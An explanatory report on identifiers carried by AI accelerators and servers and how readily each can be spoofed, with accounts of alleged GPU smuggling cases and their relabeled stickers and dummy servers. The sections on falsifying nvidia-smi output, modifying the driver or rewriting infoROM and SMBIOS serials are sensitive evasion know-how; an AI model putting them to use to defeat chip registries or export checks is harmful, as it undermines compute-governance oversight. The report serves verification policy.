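# Unique identifiers on AI accelerators and servers, and how easily they are spoofed

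## What an identifier must do to anchor a record of one chip

An AI accelerator is a processor built or used for AI computation, together with its memory and circuit board. Most accelerators in data centers are graphics processing units (GPUs), and NVIDIA makes most of these. An accelerator leaves the factory with several identifiers: a serial number on a sticker, other numbers that software can read, an ID in the silicon and, on recent models, a secret cryptographic key. Manufacturers added them mainly to trace faults, honor warranties and secure rented computers. Policy researchers now want to use them to keep a list of who holds which chip.

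A chip registry is a record of individual chips with their owners and locations. Part of the demand for a registry comes from export enforcement. In December 2025, US authorities shut down a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA GPUs to China under false shipping documents, as Cankaya recounts in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips it made*. The rest comes from work on possible treaties. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a party to a treaty would need to know that nobody else has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers, because new training methods let many sites work together and covert sites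 may be hard to find, while the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

*How We Can Regulate AI*, an early proposal in the magazine Asterisk, would create a registry that lists the unique number each advanced AI chip already carries alongside its owner's name. Fewer than two dozen facilities can make these chips, and the essay calls the numbers relatively hard to remove. According to eeNews Europe's *Call to tag and track high end AI chips*, a report with Cambridge co-authors proposed a regularly audited international registry to which producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. The report also suggested adding a new unique identifier to each chip, which The Next Web (2024) presented as a measure against espionage and smuggling.

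*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, describes a registry that tracks each chip from fabrication to destruction, as nuclear inspectors do with fissile material. Ansari rates registry systems "near-term", meaning that they need engineering work but no fundamental research. That rating applies to the record-keeping system and doesn't cover whether an owner who wants to cheat could spoof the identifiers in it, which is much easier with some kinds of identifier than with others.

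### From die to rack

People use "chip" loosely for several layers of hardware, but an identifier always refers to something more specific. The DGX B300, an NVIDIA-branded server, has all of these layers. It belongs to the Blackwell Ultra generation. NVIDIA says the next generation, Vera Rubin, is ramping into full production.

The lowest level is the die, a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. NVIDIA's technical description of Blackwell Ultra lists two compute dies per GPU, each about as large as chipmaking equipment can print in one exposure. A very fast link joins them, and they appear to software as one processor. Beside them are eight stacks of memory, each twelve dies high. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* gives the same number of compute dies and stacks. The package is the sealed part that holds all these dies, close to a hundred in total.

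The package sits on a module, a circuit board that plugs into the server. In the DGX B300, eight modules share one large baseboard. According to the user guide from NVIDIA (2025), the server also contains two switch chips that connect the GPUs, two Intel processors, eight ConnectX-8 network cards, two BlueField-3 cards for storage and management traffic, and twelve power supplies. The server is ten rack units tall.

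| Layer | Number in one DGX B300 | Identifier that names it |
|---|---|---|
| Die | 16 compute dies | Electronic chip ID (ECID), a number in the die's fuses; device key, a secret held in the silicon |
| Package | 8 | GPU UUID, a unique number that the driver software reports |
| Module | 8 | Board serial number, on a label and usually in the module's memory |
| Server | 1 | Server or chassis serial number |
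| Rack | The server fills part of one | Rack serial number, where the seller assigns one |

An AI server has several times as many serial numbers as accelerators. NVIDIA's guide to finding GPU serial numbers (2023) shows separate records for the chassis, the baseboard and the GPU. Each power supply also has its own serial number (NVIDIA, DGX B300 service manual, 2025), as does each network card (NVIDIA, *Finding the GUID/MAC and Serial Number on the Adapter Card*). A server with one chassis, one baseboard, eight GPU modules, twelve power supplies and ten network cards therefore has 32 serial numbers, not counting those on drives or memory sticks. Eight of the 32 identify accelerators, and none identifies a die.

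Larger systems add the rack as another layer. The GB300 NVL72 is a full rack sold as one machine, with 36 "superchips" that each join one CPU to two Blackwell Ultra GPUs. NVIDIA's *Appendix B* lists four GPUs per compute tray, which makes 18 trays, 72 GPUs and 144 compute dies. The rack can also have a serial number, which Lenovo's *Installation guidelines* tell owners to enter on a website to see a list of parts.

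NVIDIA has changed which layer it counts when naming a rack. It announced the first Vera Rubin rack as the NVL144, after the number of GPU dies, and now sells it as the NVL72, after the number of GPUs, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. The hardware is the same. A treaty that capped "chips" without naming the layer would leave room for a dispute over a factor of two in the count.

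### Why the layer matters

A server keeps its serial number when one of its accelerators is replaced. Lenovo's *Install a GPU and heat sink module* describes how to replace a single B300 module in one of Lenovo's servers. The module and its heat sink come as one part, held by four screws in one of eight sockets. Replacing it is ordinary maintenance, though it requires a trained technician, a second person, a lifting device and a special jig. If the owner replaced all eight modules, every server-level record would still be correct, even though every accelerator in the server would be new.

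A server's serial number doesn't identify the chips inside unless someone keeps a second record linking the two and updates it after each repair. A registry of modules is better because it can show that one board serial number has disappeared and another has appeared. The registry's operator then has to find out whether the missing module went back to the maker, to a scrapyard or to a buyer abroad.

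NVIDIA is stricter with its own machine, whose service manual leaves GPU modules off the list of parts that customers may replace themselves. The list does include the plug-in card that holds the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that reports on the server's parts even when the main system is off. An inventory taken through the BMC therefore depends on a part that the owner can replace.

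Identifiers close to the computing silicon tend to be harder to read, which complicates using the lowest layer for a registry. An inspector can read a sticker by eye or with a barcode reader, and driver software will print a serial number in a second. To read the number in a die's fuses, Cankaya explains, an inspector has to use an adapter to reach the chip's test pins on the circuit board. Much of the argument about registries is about how to handle this difficulty.

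### Four tests for an identifier

A LessWrong proposal for a coordination body for compute governance calls for identifiers that are difficult to remove, forge or swap and that software can query remotely. It acknowledges that perfect protection is hard to achieve when owners have unlimited physical access to the chips. Four tests cover similar requirements, and an identifier can pass any one of them while failing the others.

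The identifier must refer to only one accelerator for as long as the record lasts. Serial numbers do not always meet this requirement. The manual for nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's command-line tool for managing GPUs, warns that a board serial number "might be shared between multiple GPUs on the same board". nvidia-smi also lets an administrator select a GPU by its position in the driver's list, but the manual warns that the order may change when the machine restarts.

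An identifier must be hard to change, and how hard depends on who might try. A state with a semiconductor laboratory could alter identifiers that a reseller with a label printer could not. Ansari argues that hardware for treaties should aim for tamper evidence, so that interference leaves traces an inspector can find, rather than absolute tamper-proofing. That standard seems right for a registry, because a falsified identifier does limited damage if the falsification can be detected.

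An identifier must be bound to the silicon that computes. It should move with the compute dies, and nobody should be able to remove it from them. A PCI bus ID, which is the GPU's address on the server's internal connections, does not meet this requirement. It identifies a position in the machine, so a replacement module in the same socket would normally inherit it. The address is still good for day-to-day management, and the nvidia-smi manual recommends that administrators refer to a GPU by either its UUID or its PCI bus ID for consistent results.

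Finally, an outsider, such as a customs officer, a regulator or an inspector from a rival state, has to be able to check the identifier. In each case the owner has the best access to the chip and may be the one cheating. The outsider needs to be able to read the number and to have some reason to believe that it came from the device in question and not from software, a label or a screen that the owner controls.

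### Four kinds of spoofing

Spoofing means making an identifier give a false answer about a device. It takes four forms.

- Alteration changes an identifier on the device that carries it. A thief rewrites the serial number stored on a stolen module, and it no longer matches the list of stolen goods.
- Copying puts one device's identifier on another. An owner sells a registered module and gives its serial number to an unregistered one.
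- Substitution presents a fake device as a real one. A casing with no working accelerator inside stands in the rack on the day of an inspection, which is the role prosecutors ascribe to the dummy servers in the Super Micro export case.
- Relay has a genuine device elsewhere do the answering. A regulator sends a query to a data center, and the server there passes it on to the real chip in another country.

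Alteration mostly helps a chip disappear from the record. Owners usually use copying, substitution and relay for the opposite purpose, to make a chip that is gone appear to still be in place, and a registry that only searches for unknown identifiers will miss all three. Copying leaves two devices with the same identifier, but the registry can catch this only if it sees both, and probably nobody will ever check the identifier of a smuggled chip in an undeclared data center.

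### Naming a device and proving which device answers

A serial number, a UUID and an ECID are all strings of characters used as names. Anyone who has read one can repeat it, however well the maker protects the place where it is stored. The engineering association IEEE-USA, quoted by Cankaya, compares the ECID to the serial number on a bank note, which is useful for recognizing stolen goods. The comparison is fair, but it also shows the limit of these identifiers, because a forger who can't alter a note in somebody else's wallet can still print its number on another note.

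Fuses make the ECID very hard to alter, but they don't stop other hardware from reporting the same number. This matters most when the check is done remotely. An inspector who holds the module and probes its test pins has some physical grounds for believing the reading. A regulator who receives the ECID over a network knows only that someone at the other end knew the number.

A secret works differently, because its holder can demonstrate possession without revealing it. Some accelerators contain a device key, a secret unique to one chip and meant never to leave it. Ansari describes such keys in NVIDIA's H100, the company's leading data-center GPU of 2023, where the factory fuses them into the GPU. A check runs as follows:

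1. The verifier picks a random number that nobody has used before and sends it to the chip as a challenge.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its device key and returns the signature.
3. The verifier tests the signature against the matching public key, which can confirm signatures but can't produce them.
4. The verifier reads the device certificate, a signed statement from the maker that this public key belongs to a genuine device.

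The exchange is called attestation when the signed answer also reports what firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls the device) is running. A cheat can't reuse a recorded answer, because the next challenge will be different. Copying the public key or certificate doesn't help either, because neither can be used to sign an answer.

The verifier learns from this only that something holding the device key has just answered. If an attacker has extracted the key, the answer may come from an ordinary computer. Scher and Thiergart treat key extraction as the main security problem for chips that report their own location, since whoever has the key can report any location.

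The signature also doesn't show where the chip is, so a machine elsewhere can pass the check by relaying the challenge to the chip, without stealing its key. The usual remedy is to time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers after a round trip of *t* seconds is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. An answer within two milliseconds puts the chip no more than 300 kilometers from the verifier's server, even if another machine relayed the message.

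## Serial numbers printed on labels, boards and boxes

A printed serial number can't be used to respond to a cryptographic challenge, and it proves nothing about the device underneath it. Shippers, repair desks and export auditors use printed numbers because anyone can read them without opening the machine, switching it on or asking the owner for a password. Prosecutors in two recent American cases have described in detail how smugglers allegedly exploited this reliance on labels.

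### Who assigns the numbers and what the barcodes hold

Each company in the supply chain numbers its own product. NVIDIA designs both the GPU and the module and has contractors build them, so a module's serial number comes from NVIDIA's series whichever factory prints the label. The company that assembles the server gives the finished machine a separate number, which it prints on the chassis and usually on the carton. A freight company may add another number to the carton.

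| Mark | Who normally applies it | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Carton label | Server maker or shipper | One box |
| Chassis label | Server maker | One server |
| Baseboard label | NVIDIA or its contractor | One board with eight GPU modules |
| Module label | NVIDIA or its contractor | One accelerator |
| Marking on the chip package | NVIDIA's contractor | Usually a model and a production batch, which many chips share |

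A label usually has a part number, which identifies the model, next to the serial number, which identifies the individual unit. The barcode normally encodes the same characters printed beside it, so a warehouse worker can scan a pallet instead of typing. Shipping labels in the electronics trade often put a short prefix before each field, such as "1P" for the supplier's part number and "S" for the serial number. A square code such as a QR code holds more text and has enough redundancy that a scanner can read it even if dirt or scratches cover part of it.

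An ordinary barcode contains no secret, so anyone with a phone camera and a label printer can reproduce one. If the maker added a digital signature to the code, an inspector could detect an invented serial number, because only the maker can produce a valid signature. A copy of a genuine label would still pass, since it would include the signature.

Printed serials work well for the purposes manufacturers intended. A seller lists them on the packing list and the buyer scans them on arrival. When a board fails, the owner gives the number to the maker, who looks up when and to whom it sold the unit. Warranty service also gives the maker some leverage over smuggled goods. NVIDIA told CRN that it provides no service or support for systems diverted to China (*Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*). NVIDIA presumably has to identify a board by its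 serial number to apply that policy.

Export audits require labels that are harder to fake, because the buyer being audited may be cheating. A US exporter may send its own compliance staff to check that a foreign buyer still has the goods. The Commerce Department can also carry out a post-shipment verification, in which one of its officers visits to check whether the hardware is at the location listed in the paperwork. In both cases the buyer controls the building and has had months to prepare.

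### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around NVIDIA's GPUs. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". In a footnote to *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the office says to treat every fact in the indictment as an allegation.

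Prosecutors allege that the three men had a company in Southeast Asia, called Company-1 in the indictment, order the servers as if for its own use. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Many of the servers were assembled in the United States and sent to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, then to Company-1. Company-1 had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China. In a few weeks of April and May 2025 alone, the conspirators allegedly diverted at least $510 million worth. The servers contained H100, H200 and B200 GPUs, all of which need a license for export to China.

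Orders on that scale attracted attention inside Super Micro. According to Fortune's (2026) report on the indictment, the company's compliance team began an audit in late 2024 and at times put shipments on hold. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying. These details come from *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment.

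Prosecutors say the conspirators staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas to show auditors, in the places where Company-1 claimed to store its purchases. Super Micro's team recorded 2,107 servers when it audited a rented warehouse in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The real servers had allegedly already gone to China. If all 2,107 were replicas of servers with eight GPUs each, a common configuration, the audit accounted for nearly 17,000 accelerators that weren't there.

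Some of the same replicas were used again in December 2025 for a Commerce Department inspection. Beforehand, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, Sun and another broker unboxed the replicas and used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial number stickers on both the replicas and the boxes. They then packed the replicas in Super Micro's own boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them, and the Justice Department has published stills. EconoTimes dates the recording to December 18, the day before the inspection, and adds that Sun allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. The Justice Department calls the staging an attempt to pass the inspection but doesn't say what the officer concluded.

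The official account leaves open whether Sun and the broker had original stickers from the real servers or new prints with the right numbers. Super Micro could have hindered the reuse of originals with labels that fell apart on removal, but neither those nor stronger glue would have stopped the use of new prints.

### What Sun admitted

Sun and Liaw both pleaded not guilty on April 1, 2026 (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro cofounder, consultant plead not guilty in US AI chip diversion case*). Sun later pleaded guilty, but reports differ on the date. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters story in AsiaOne, dates the plea to Thursday, October 8, 2026, while EconoTimes refers to a plea agreement of November 12. October must be right for the plea itself, because MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion* reported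 it on October 9 from newly unsealed court documents, and other outlets followed within a day. The November date may belong to a later filing.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods from the United States, defraud the country and obstruct justice. The March indictment had charged him with only the first three. The plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). The deal requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, EconoTimes reports, and a judge will sentence him on September 8, 2027.

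Sun's plea settles his guilt as a conspirator, but reports of it still attribute the dummy servers and the hair dryer to the indictment, and none quotes him describing what he did in the warehouse. His plea establishes nothing against the other two men. Liaw denies the charges and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang remains at large. Super Micro is not a defendant. An investigation led by its board found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme, though Fortune (2026) notes that the company gave few details of the findings.

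### What the stickers were for

None of the published accounts describes the procedure the auditors or the Commerce officer followed, but the preparations give a good idea of what the conspirators expected. They allegedly worked on stickers and boxes, and the machines inside didn't function. That only makes sense if they thought the inspector would compare the numbers on the labels with numbers on paper, without turning the machines on. The August count suggests they had reason to think so.

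Any electronic reading would have exposed a non-working replica, because it has no driver software to report a GPU's serial number and no device key to sign a challenge. An inspector who switched on a few machines chosen at random would have discovered the fakes within the hour. Removing a lid might have been enough, depending on how much the makers had put inside.

Auditors have ordinary reasons not to do this. A server with eight H100s can draw around ten kilowatts at full load, and a storage warehouse may have no suitable supply. The machines are heavy and come in sealed cartons, and a buyer who really is storing new equipment for later use has good reason to object to unpacking it. Company-1's cover story suited these limits well because nobody expects to see stored goods running.

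The case is also an imperfect test of labels, because the indictment describes corruption as well as forgery. A "friendly" auditor could have ignored an electronic check as easily as a forged label. A more ambitious cheat could put a cheap working computer inside the casing and program it to report the serial number the inspector expected, so serial numbers stored in device memory are vulnerable too.

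Better record-keeping would not have helped much. If a registry had held the correct printed serial number of every server that Company-1 bought, and the dummies had carried matching stickers, an inspector scanning them would have confirmed each entry. The inspection would have made people more confident in the registry even though the real servers were in another country. Of the four kinds of spoofing, this combines substitution (a fake device) with copying (a real device's number). The attacker needs a warehouse, convincing replicas of the servers and a supply of stickers, and the replicas are by far the most expensive part.

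### The Houston relabeling case

A smuggler with real GPUs in an American warehouse instead has to get them past anyone who might recognize them. This is allegedly why a $160 million smuggling network relabeled its GPUs before US authorities shut it down in December 2025, in an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper.

In that case, Alan Hao Hsu of Missouri City, Texas, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The deception it describes in Hsu's part of the case is false shipping paperwork. The relabeling was alleged in separate complaints against two other men, Fanyue "Tom" Gong and Benlin Yuan, and was unproven when the Department announced the complaints.

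*Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), by a Commerce Department special agent, describes what an undercover colleague saw in a New Jersey warehouse on May 12, 2025. Two workers with open boxes of NVIDIA baseboards were removing NVIDIA labels or sticking new ones over the product codes. The new labels came on preprinted sheets and had new barcodes and the brand name SANDKYAN. Agents found no sign that the brand exists. When the undercover agent asked why the labels had to change, one worker said it was for "export purposes".

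The agents returned the next day and found that someone had taped over the cartons' anti-tampering tape. New stickers described the contents as "Adapter Group", made in Taiwan, and carried new product numbers, carton IDs, serial numbers and QR codes. The network's export filings used similar descriptions, stated that the goods needed no license and left the export classification number blank.

The complaint against Gong, which the U.S. Department of Justice has also published, quotes from a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". Gong allegedly announced the shifts in the chat, and someone else posted tracking numbers for parcels of labels. One member asked for the measurements of a GPU so that two labels would cover "the barcode and NVIDIA trademark". After seeing a photograph of the work, the same member added that "those eight small labels need to be applied too".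 On April 29, 2025, a member reported that the group had finished all 60 units. Agents think "units" meant baseboards, in which case one day's work would have hidden the identity of about 480 accelerators.

The forgery was careless. One batch of labels read "made in China", but the cartons seen a few days later were marked as made in Taiwan. The same labels had the part number 900-210100022, which starts with the same eight digits as NVIDIA's part numbers for its H100 plug-in cards. An online search for the number might have raised suspicion, but the labels only had to fool someone who glanced at a box of "adapters" and had no reason to look further.

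Even so, the relabeling hindered investigators who had the hardware in hand. Fox lists everything the government detained, about $30.3 million worth, and most entries give an exact model, but 23 baseboards appear as "unknown part and model due to label modifications". Software could still read the model from a working board, so the fake labels probably delayed identification rather than preventing it. A delay may be enough to get hardware past a customs officer who has only a few minutes per pallet.

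The same complaint alleges that when an associate told an employee of Yuan's company to put fake labels on another shipment, Yuan objected that they could cause problems, and the employee removed the NVIDIA labels and left the GPUs bare. The buyers believed that the undercover agent had stolen the New Jersey goods, and they sent six people to inspect them before paying $1 million to get them back. The six opened every box, with an inventory and photographs of NVIDIA labels and of the relabeled baseboards. Covering a label rather than destroying it may have suited this trade, since a customer who needs to identify the goods can peel off the false label to see the original.

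This is the simplest form of alteration, and a registry of printed serials offers little protection against it. An officer who scans a SANDKYAN barcode will find no match in the registry, but the same is true of any unregistered product, so the result doesn't identify the item as a relabeled NVIDIA board. Audits can show that certain registered NVIDIA boards are missing, but only once somebody has gone to look for them.

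### Tamper-evident labels and etched marks

Tamper-evident labels make it harder to move a genuine label from one machine to another, which may be what happened with the hair dryer. Some use a film that breaks into fragments when someone lifts it, and others leave the word "VOID" on the surface. They cost little, but they don't stop anyone from printing a new label and sticking it on a dummy. To counter that, the label must also be hard to make, for example by using holograms or special inks, and the inspector must know what a genuine one looks like.

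An inspector can learn from a damaged seal only that someone opened or removed something. Honest owners routinely do this when they unpack cartons, test boards and replace failed modules, and resellers repack what they sell. In the New Jersey warehouse, new tape visibly covered the anti-tampering tape, which was a sign of interference. That sign would have mattered only if an officer further along the route had looked at the tape and had the authority to hold the pallet. Agents went to the warehouse because of information they had received, not because of the tape.

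Seals work better when the inspector owns them. For decades the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, recorded the scratches inside each of its metal seals before use and compared them after removal. A forger who copied the outside of a seal, including its number, would still have had the wrong scratches. Doing the same for servers would require an inspectorate to attach its own seals, keep the reference images and return to check the seals against them. It would also limit repairs, because the server's owner couldn't open a sealed chassis without an inspector's consent.

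A code printed on the circuit board, or etched by laser into the board or chip package, is more durable than a sticker, which can be peeled off with a hair dryer. Removing the code takes abrasion or chemicals, which tend to leave a surface that looks wrong under magnification. Dealers in counterfeit chips have nonetheless ground off old markings and printed new ones for many years, and buyers of military and aerospace parts pay laboratories to look for the signs. Altering the marking on a data-center GPU is riskier, because it may be on bare silicon and a slip could ruin a part worth tens of thousands of dollars.

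The package would be the best place for a printed identifier, because it is the closest a visible mark can be to the computing silicon. But the existing marking usually identifies only a batch, and the heat sink covers it. To see it in Lenovo's B300 server, an inspector would have to remove the whole module and then separate the chip from its cooler. Few owners would allow that on a running system, and most inspectors would not want to be responsible for reassembling it.

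A unique code on the edge of the module would be easier to reach, and NVIDIA could add one at modest cost. It would slow relabeling and help police identify stolen boards, but it would have stopped neither of the alleged schemes. The New Jersey crew could have covered an etched code with the same SANDKYAN sticker. The people who built the dummy servers could have used a laser engraver, which costs a few thousand dollars, to put the missing machines' codes on their replicas.

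## Serial numbers and UUIDs reported by software

A working GPU, unlike the dummy servers in the Super Micro case, has several identifying numbers that software can read. Administrators use these numbers every day to find faulty cards and keep inventories, and can usually trust them because they run the machines themselves. An inspector has more reason to doubt the numbers, because they come through a computer that the owner controls.

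### What NVIDIA's software reports

NVIDIA's tools can show four numbers that might be useful in a registry. One is the board serial number, which NVIDIA defines as "a globally unique immutable alphanumeric value" that matches the number printed on the board, so a technician can compare the two. According to NVIDIA's programming manual *Device Queries*, the software can report the serial number only for products with an infoROM, a small store of settings and records in the board's flash memory. This implies that the infoROM holds the serial number, although the manual explicitly says this only of the part number.

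Consumer cards report serial numbers less consistently. A user in the forum thread *Nvidia gpu serial numbers* found that GeForce cards always showed "N/A" instead of a serial number in output that other people had posted. Newer drivers do report one for some GeForce cards.

The GPU UUID is a five-part string of hexadecimal digits that the driver reports for every NVIDIA product. It doesn't match anything printed on the board, so nobody can check it by eye. NVIDIA's manuals don't say where it comes from. In the forum thread *How to get GPU's UUID directly*, a developer asked for the address where the hardware stores it. The thread also quotes a Linux system file that should display the UUID but showed only question marks.

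The per-device identifier (PDI) is a 64-bit number that NVIDIA guarantees to be unique to one GPU. Software can read it on GPUs from the Pascal generation of 2016 onward.

Software can read the chassis serial number, along with the GPU's slot and tray, from the Blackwell generation onward. In rack-sized machines, "chassis" seems to mean the whole rack. An older version of the data format, in NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2026), has a 16-byte field for a rack identifier, of which Blackwell systems fill 13 bytes. The newer version, in NVIDIA's *nvmlPlatformInfo_v2_t*, has a chassis serial number field of the same size. A sample in NVIDIA's switch manual shows that network switches report a chassis serial number too, which lets an administrator match the GPUs and switches in one rack. The number describes a GPU's surroundings, so it presumably changes if the owner moves the GPU to another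 rack.

| Number | What it names | Matches a label? | Where it is stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board serial number | Module | Yes | Apparently the infoROM |
| GPU UUID | GPU | No | Not documented |
| PDI | GPU | Not documented | Not documented |
| Chassis serial number | Server or rack around the GPU | Normally | Not documented |

Some other fields sound like identifiers but aren't. The driver itself assigns the "Board ID", and the "Module ID" only distinguishes the GPUs within one server.

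### AMD, Intel and Huawei

AMD's Instinct accelerators have a product serial number, which the Linux driver reads from a memory chip on the board. They also have a unique ID for the GPU itself, which stays the same when the card moves to another computer. This ID is the closest equivalent to NVIDIA's PDI.

Intel's Gaudi accelerators report a serial number and a UUID. In the software for Intel's Data Center GPU Max series, "serial number" is meant to identify the chip and "board number" the board, which differs from NVIDIA's usage. Either field may contain the word "unknown". For some Intel GPUs, the driver builds the UUID from the model code and the PCI address, so the UUID identifies a slot rather than a particular card.

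The management tool for Huawei's Ascend accelerators reports a serial number for the card and separate die IDs for the processor on it.

A registry that asked owners for "the serial number" of each accelerator would therefore collect board numbers from some and chip numbers from others. It would instead have to name the exact field for each maker, and probably for each product line.

### The server's own records

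Each time a server starts, its firmware prepares a set of tables in a standard format called SMBIOS. The tables contain the server's maker, model, serial number and 128-bit UUID, as well as serial numbers for the main board and chassis. The operating system reads the tables from memory, and inventory programs usually take the server's identity from them.

Many parts also have a small memory chip that stores their part number, serial number and date of manufacture in a "field-replaceable unit" (FRU) record. The usual format has separate areas for the chassis, the board and the finished product, but makers don't always fill them in. In one of NVIDIA's sample records for a GPU baseboard, the board and product areas contain the same serial number and the chassis area is blank. The sample for a GPU module contains that serial number too, so it is presumably a placeholder. Anyone building a registry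 from such records would need to know which area to read.

Network cards also have their own addresses. NVIDIA prints a MAC address on the label of cards that use Ethernet, the ordinary network standard, and a GUID on the label of cards that use InfiniBand, a faster network common in AI clusters. Cards that support both networks have both identifiers, and the MAC address is derived from the GUID.

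Several of these fields are open to change by design.

| Field | Who may change it, and why |
|---|---|
| System serial number and UUID in SMBIOS | A technician, after replacing the main board |
| Asset tag | The owner, for its own inventory |
| FRU record | Someone with administrator rights on the BMC or the maker's service tool, unless the maker has locked the record |
| MAC address in use | The operating system's administrator, for example to set up virtual machines |
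| Hostname stored on an NVIDIA GPU | The administrator; it disappears when the GPU resets |
| NVIDIA board serial number, UUID and PDI | Nobody, using the commands in NVIDIA's manuals |

This flexibility exists mainly for repairs. A new main board arrives without the old server's identity, which warranties and software licenses may depend on. HPE and Lenovo therefore tell technicians to enter the original serial number after fitting the new board. An owner with administrator access could use the same function to enter another server's number in a few minutes. The SMBIOS standard also has a special value for a UUID that is missing but can be set later.

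The MAC address standard likewise reserves one bit to mark an address that an administrator has assigned. The factory address normally stays on the card and its label, but other computers on the network receive only the address in use.

NVIDIA gives owners no option to change an accelerator's serial number or UUID. Administrators can use nvidia-smi to change settings such as power limits, clock speeds and memory error correction, but not these identifiers.

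### From the board to the screen

When an administrator asks for the serial number of an H100 in a Linux server, the answer passes through several layers of software:

1. The factory writes the number into the module's infoROM, where it stays when the power is off.
2. A small processor on the GPU handles many of the management tasks that the driver once did on the server's main processor. The firmware for it comes with the driver, according to NVIDIA's *Chapter 27. GSP Firmware*.
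3. The kernel driver, which is the part of NVIDIA's driver that runs inside the operating system's core, passes the request to the GPU and brings back the reply.
4. A software library called NVML turns the reply into a string of at most 29 characters. NVIDIA also offers the library to other companies as a basis for their own tools.
5. The nvidia-smi program prints the string on the screen or writes it to a file. Monitoring software may send it over a network instead.

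The server's administrator installs everything from the second step onward. NVIDIA signs the GPU's firmware, which makes it hard to modify, but the owner can falsify the reported identifier at any later step without touching the module.

Serial numbers are easiest to fake at the last step, the output of nvidia-smi. Anyone who can run a program on the server can write one that prints eight chosen serial numbers in nvidia-smi's usual layout. This takes minutes and doesn't require a GPU. Falsifying NVML, the library nvidia-smi reads from, requires administrator access and perhaps a few days of a programmer's time. Every tool built on the library would then report the false numbers, including tools from companies that had no part in the fraud.

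An inspector could bring clean copies of nvidia-smi and NVML, but these tools would still get their data from the owner's kernel driver. NVIDIA publishes the driver's source code with every release and explains how to build it. Blackwell and later GPUs work only with this open-source version. Customers can check what the code does, but an owner can also build a version that substitutes one serial number for another. Keeping the source closed would make this somewhat harder but wouldn't prevent it, because skilled programmers can modify a closed driver too.

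When NVIDIA calls a serial number or UUID "immutable", it is describing the value on the device, not the value that software displays. A registry that accepted nvidia-smi output from owners would therefore be relying on the owners' own statements, even though the output looks like a measurement.

The same limit applies to automated inventories. NVIDIA's *Inventory* explains that the company's Fleet Intelligence service gets its data from an agent that the owner installs on each server. This limit doesn't apply to signed answers, which rely on the fused key described in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025).

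Inspectors can make falsification harder by starting the server from their own drive, with an operating system and driver they trust. The owner would then have to interfere at a lower level, in the server's firmware or on the module. But the server has to stop work for this, which owners of expensive accelerators will resist.

### Changing the stored number

A forger could also rewrite the serial number in the infoROM. All untampered software would then read the false number, even on the inspector's own operating system. The forger would need the module on a workbench, or a service tool like the ones NVIDIA's repair staff presumably have.

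NVIDIA provides a function that reads the infoROM from flash memory and verifies its checksums, which are short values calculated from the data. Checksums catch accidental damage, but they don't show who wrote the data, because anyone who knows the formula can calculate new ones for altered contents. If the infoROM has no stronger protection, a repair shop could probably rewrite it with equipment costing a few hundred dollars. The main drawback would be the risk of ruining the module.

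The UUID and PDI identify the GPU, so they would probably stay the same if someone rewrote the board's serial number. The operator of a registry that had recorded all three would then see a known GPU with a new board serial number. The same mismatch would appear if NVIDIA moved a GPU to a new board during a legitimate repair, so the operator would still have to ask for an explanation.

### A second reading through the BMC

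An inspector can also read a GPU's serial number through the server's baseboard management controller (BMC), which normally reaches the GPU over separate management wiring and doesn't need the GPU driver. NVIDIA's guide shows where GPU serial numbers appear on the BMC web pages of Dell, HPE and Lenovo servers. Programs can also fetch them in a standard format called Redfish. According to the guide, some servers have no BMC, and some BMCs can't list a GPU's serial number.

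Dell already uses the two routes together for repairs. A customer may send nvidia-smi output showing errors on one of a server's ten GPUs, although the server itself has registered no fault. Dell's support article *PowerEdge* tells staff to look for that GPU's serial number in the server's own hardware report, which gives the slot. The UUID works too, but Dell finds the serial number easier to search for.

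An inspector could make the same comparison to look for fraud. If the owner had altered only the driver, the BMC would still list the real serial numbers, and the two lists would differ. To avoid a mismatch, the owner would have to falsify both lists in the same way, which would take perhaps weeks instead of days and require knowledge of that server's management firmware.

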